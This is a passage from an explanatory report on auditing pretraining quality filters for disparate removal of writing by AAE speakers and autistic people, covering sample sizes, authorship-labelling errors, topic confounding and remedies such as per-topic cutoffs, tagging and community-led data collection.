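At a 10 percent retention rate, an auditor needs about 3,200 pages from each group, all by different people. Even with unlimited comparison pages, the group being tested would have to supply roughly 1,500 or more. If each writer supplied ten pages, and the pass-or-fail results for pages by the same writer had a correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 9,000 pages from 900 writers.

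Some groups have too few sites to audit this way. Lucy and colleagues found about 21 sites by neopronoun users, and a filter that keeps 10 percent of sites would be expected to keep two of them.

Pairing each draft with a corrected version makes better use of a small group, because each writer serves as their own comparison. If 3 percent of pages pass the filter only when corrected and 1 percent pass only as drafts, about 800 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. A study that recruits dyslexic volunteers could collect that many.

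### Knowing who wrote a text

Each way of identifying writers misses some people or includes the wrong ones, and each can expose people to some risk.

| Method | Main source of error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description on a website or profile | Misses people who don't disclose | Moderate: the statement is public, but its author made it for another purpose |
| Forum membership | Includes relatives and visitors, and ties the group to one topic | Moderate to high: members may be writing for each other |
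| Dialect classifier | Mistakes slang, names and keyword lists for dialect | Moderate: the same program can profile individuals |
| Recruited writers | Small samples of volunteers, who may write differently for a study | Low, if they consent and researchers store little |
| Clinical diagnosis | Misses undiagnosed people | High: requires medical information |

Self-description can be accurate for simple facts. Lucy and colleagues estimate that their country labels were right for 91 percent of websites. Self-description is less reliable for autism. *Using Twitter to Detect Psychological Characteristics of Self-Identified Persons With Autism* relied on diagnoses that nobody had confirmed. It also points out that autistic people who identify themselves on Twitter are probably younger and better educated than other autistic people, and may be more comfortable discussing their autism.

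In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley recommend that a more controlled study verify every participant's autism evaluation. This would remove most people wrongly counted as autistic, but requiring an existing diagnosis would leave many autistic people out. They cite research in which 80 percent of autistic women were still undiagnosed at 18. An auditor could avoid this problem by offering evaluations to all participants, but that would be expensive.

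Wrong labels can change the result of the worked example completely. Suppose half the pages labelled as the group's, in both topics, are really by other people, and that the filter treats them like comparison pages. The 15 percent rate for news is then the average of 17.5 percent for the mislabelled pages and 12.5 percent for the group's real ones. For personal pages, the real rate is 2.5 percent. With the comparison group's topic mix, the filter keeps 6.5 percent of the group's real pages, and the adjusted ratio falls from 0.825 to 0.65. The general formula is

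true ratio = 1 − (1 − measured ratio) / share of labels that are right

The interval doubles in width as well, to between 0.49 and 0.82.

But if the mislabelled half consists of keyword lists that the filter always rejects, the filter must keep 16.5 percent of the group's real pages to produce the same measured rate, and the adjusted ratio is 1.65. So the same data could mean that the filter excludes the group or strongly favours it. This is a risk for AAE because the dialect classifier in *Data Caricatures* often labelled such lists as AAE. Researchers can address it by having speakers check a sample of the labelled pages and calculating the retention rate only on the pages they confirm.

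Lending researchers have studied this problem for longer, since many lenders don't record applicants' race and auditors have to infer it from names and addresses. One method assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability passes a threshold. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that this can exaggerate a disparity when the labelling errors are related to the outcome. A dialect classifier could cause the same error if it gives its highest probabilities to pages full of slang and the filter scores slang low. The auditor would then be comparing the pages most likely to fail with the pages most likely to pass.

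Another method counts each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that this necessarily understates the gap if Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than white applicants. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) develops corrections that work with probabilities or yes-or-no labels. An auditor who can't check labels by hand should at least calculate the ratio both ways and see how much the results differ.

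### The deleted autism classifier

A classifier for autistic writing would be a poor audit tool even if it raised no ethical problems. In *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Jaiswal and Washington (2024) collected 3.1 million tweets from 17,323 people who identified themselves as autistic and 3.4 million from a control group, but their best model for single tweets was right 73 percent of the time.

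That accuracy comes from a data set in which nearly half the tweets were from the autism group. If 3 percent of writers on the web were autistic, and the model was right 73 percent of the time for both groups, only about 8 percent of the people it labelled autistic would actually be autistic. A true retention ratio of 0.65 would then be measured as 0.97 by the formula above, and an auditor would probably conclude that the filter was fair.

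Jaiswal and Washington wanted to make autism screening cheaper. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and they encrypted the user IDs, but they had not asked the people who wrote the tweets for permission. They realized that insurers could use such a model to profile people, colleges to assess applicants, and governments to watch citizens. They deleted the models and the data, which they had never shared with anyone, according to an *Addendum* by Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024).

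*Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data* (Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues, 2024) argues that approval by an ethics board doesn't by itself make a study ethical, and that autistic people should lead such projects or help design them from the start. A filter audit could follow this advice without collecting anyone's writing. Many quality filters are small enough to run on a laptop, so volunteers could score their own writing at home and send back only the score, the length and the broad topic.

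### When topic is part of the harm

Topic explained more than half of the gap in the worked example, but that part of the gap can still be harmful. Suppose an autistic group and a comparison group each have 10,000 pages, and 1,000 of the autistic group's pages describe sensory overload, compared with 50 of the comparison group's. A filter rejects every page about sensory overload and keeps 10 percent of everything else. It keeps 900 of the autistic group's pages and 995 of the comparison group's, a raw ratio of 0.90. Among pages on other subjects the ratio is 1, so an audit that adjusted for topic would show no gap, even though the corpus had lost all first-hand writing about sensory overload.

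The raw ratio shows how much of its writing a group loses, and the adjusted ratio helps show whether style is a cause. A good audit reports both, along with the losses in each topic.

For subjects about a group's own life, the auditor should also check who wrote the surviving pages. If autistic people wrote 40 percent of the pages about autism before filtering and 15 percent afterwards, the filter has removed most of the pages they wrote, even if most pages about autism remain.

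### Through the whole pipeline

After testing one filter, the auditor repeats the measurement at every stage, from language identification to the final quality cutoff, using only the pages that reached that stage. The auditor can then test the reward model with paired questions and answers. Yang found that changing a single component narrowed some measured dialect gaps but did not close the overall gap, and argues that researchers should evaluate any proposed fix across the whole pipeline. A developer could relax a quality filter and see no change in the corpus because a word list had already removed the same pages.

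Few outsiders can do all of this because auditing a pretraining filter, unlike Harvey and colleagues' audit of chatbots, requires the filter itself or a faithful copy. For most commercial models, only the developer can run such an audit.

### Changing what filters learn from

The obvious remedy is to broaden the classifier's reference corpus so that it includes good writing in many styles. The nearest published experiment is on safety filters for image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines filters that treat prompts differently by dialect, and retrains them on equal amounts of text in six varieties of English while keeping the total fixed. It also tests a method that is useful when dialect text is scarce, which leaves the data unbalanced but draws evenly from each variety during training and concentrates on whichever variety the filter handles worst. No one seems to have published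 the same experiment for a pretraining quality filter.

A developer can also add nonstandard text to the corpus directly. Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did this for Basque in *BERnaT* (2025). They trained models on 1.2 billion words of standard text, with or without another 209 million words from social media and from books mostly written before Basque was standardized.

| Model size | Standard tasks, without → with | Nonstandard tasks, without → with |
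|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 74.1 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 70.6 |
| 124 million | 75.3 → 75.4 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| 355 million | 76.8 → 77.9 | 73.1 → 73.8 |

Azurmendi and colleagues conclude that the added text helps the largest model on both kinds of task. The gain on the nine standard tasks comes entirely from one, working out which words refer to the same thing, where the score rose from 58.0 to 69.7. Without that task, the average would have fallen from 79.2 to 78.9. On the one test written in present-day dialects, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model scored 72.8 with the added text and 74.1 without it. The experiment is good evidence that nonstandard text does little harm, but weaker evidence that it helps dialect speakers.

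### Separate cutoffs

Some developers already use different cutoffs for different kinds of text. For *FineWeb2*, Hugging Face set filter thresholds separately for each language and trained 207 test models to choose the method, aiming for the best benchmark scores rather than equal retention. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages within each topic. *Organize the Web* also applies quality filters topic by topic.

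Such cutoffs would help the group in the worked example, and applying them would not require knowing who wrote each page. If the filter kept 10 percent of the comparison group's pages in each topic, and the ratios within topics stayed the same, it would keep 7.7 percent of the group's pages overall, raising the raw ratio from 0.60 to 0.77.

A separate cutoff for African American English (AAE) or for autistic writers would require labeling every page by group, which would introduce errors and privacy problems. The more lenient cutoff would also apply to keyword lists mislabeled as AAE.

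### Tags and published statistics

A developer can also attach scores to pages and let whoever uses the corpus decide which pages to keep. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a web corpus released this way, and Deas and colleagues drew the pages for their filter test from it. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) tags 23.6 billion documents by topic, type of page, complexity and quality. Selecting documents with simple filters on these tags produced training sets that did 24.5 percent better than the best open web-based sets for science and engineering, and 8 percent worse for mathematics.

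Tagging makes audits much easier, because anyone can try a new cutoff on the same pages. It raises a group's retention ratio only if developers train on the pages they would previously have deleted.

If developers published removal statistics, outsiders could track how a filter's effect changes between versions. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to release word lists with figures on how often the lists flag text about different groups. *DiaLLM* gives a small example of such reporting in its table of retention rates. The table's odd pattern shows that such figures should be published with an explanation.

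A retention rate also can't show whether the filter was right to remove a page. Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators what harm could come from keeping each of 500 sentences and what harm could come from removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the content that the filters flagged. The figure for web text in general may be quite different, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46). A developer could ask people from the affected group the same questions.

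### Paid collection led by communities

Collecting new text bypasses the filter. Stranisci and colleagues recommend data sovereignty, under which a community controls how others collect and use its data. An organisation of AAE speakers or autistic people could commission everyday writing, pay the contributors and decide which developers may use it.

No one seems to have trained a language model on such a collection from either group and published the effect. The collection would be small. If 10,000 people each contributed 5,000 words, they would produce 50 million words, or 0.0005 percent of a corpus of 10 trillion words. A developer could repeat the text several times during training, but a small number of contributors would then strongly influence how the model represents everyone in their group.

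The filter's retention ratio would not change. To find out whether the collection had helped, an auditor would have to compare how models trained with and without it perform on new writing by people who had not contributed.
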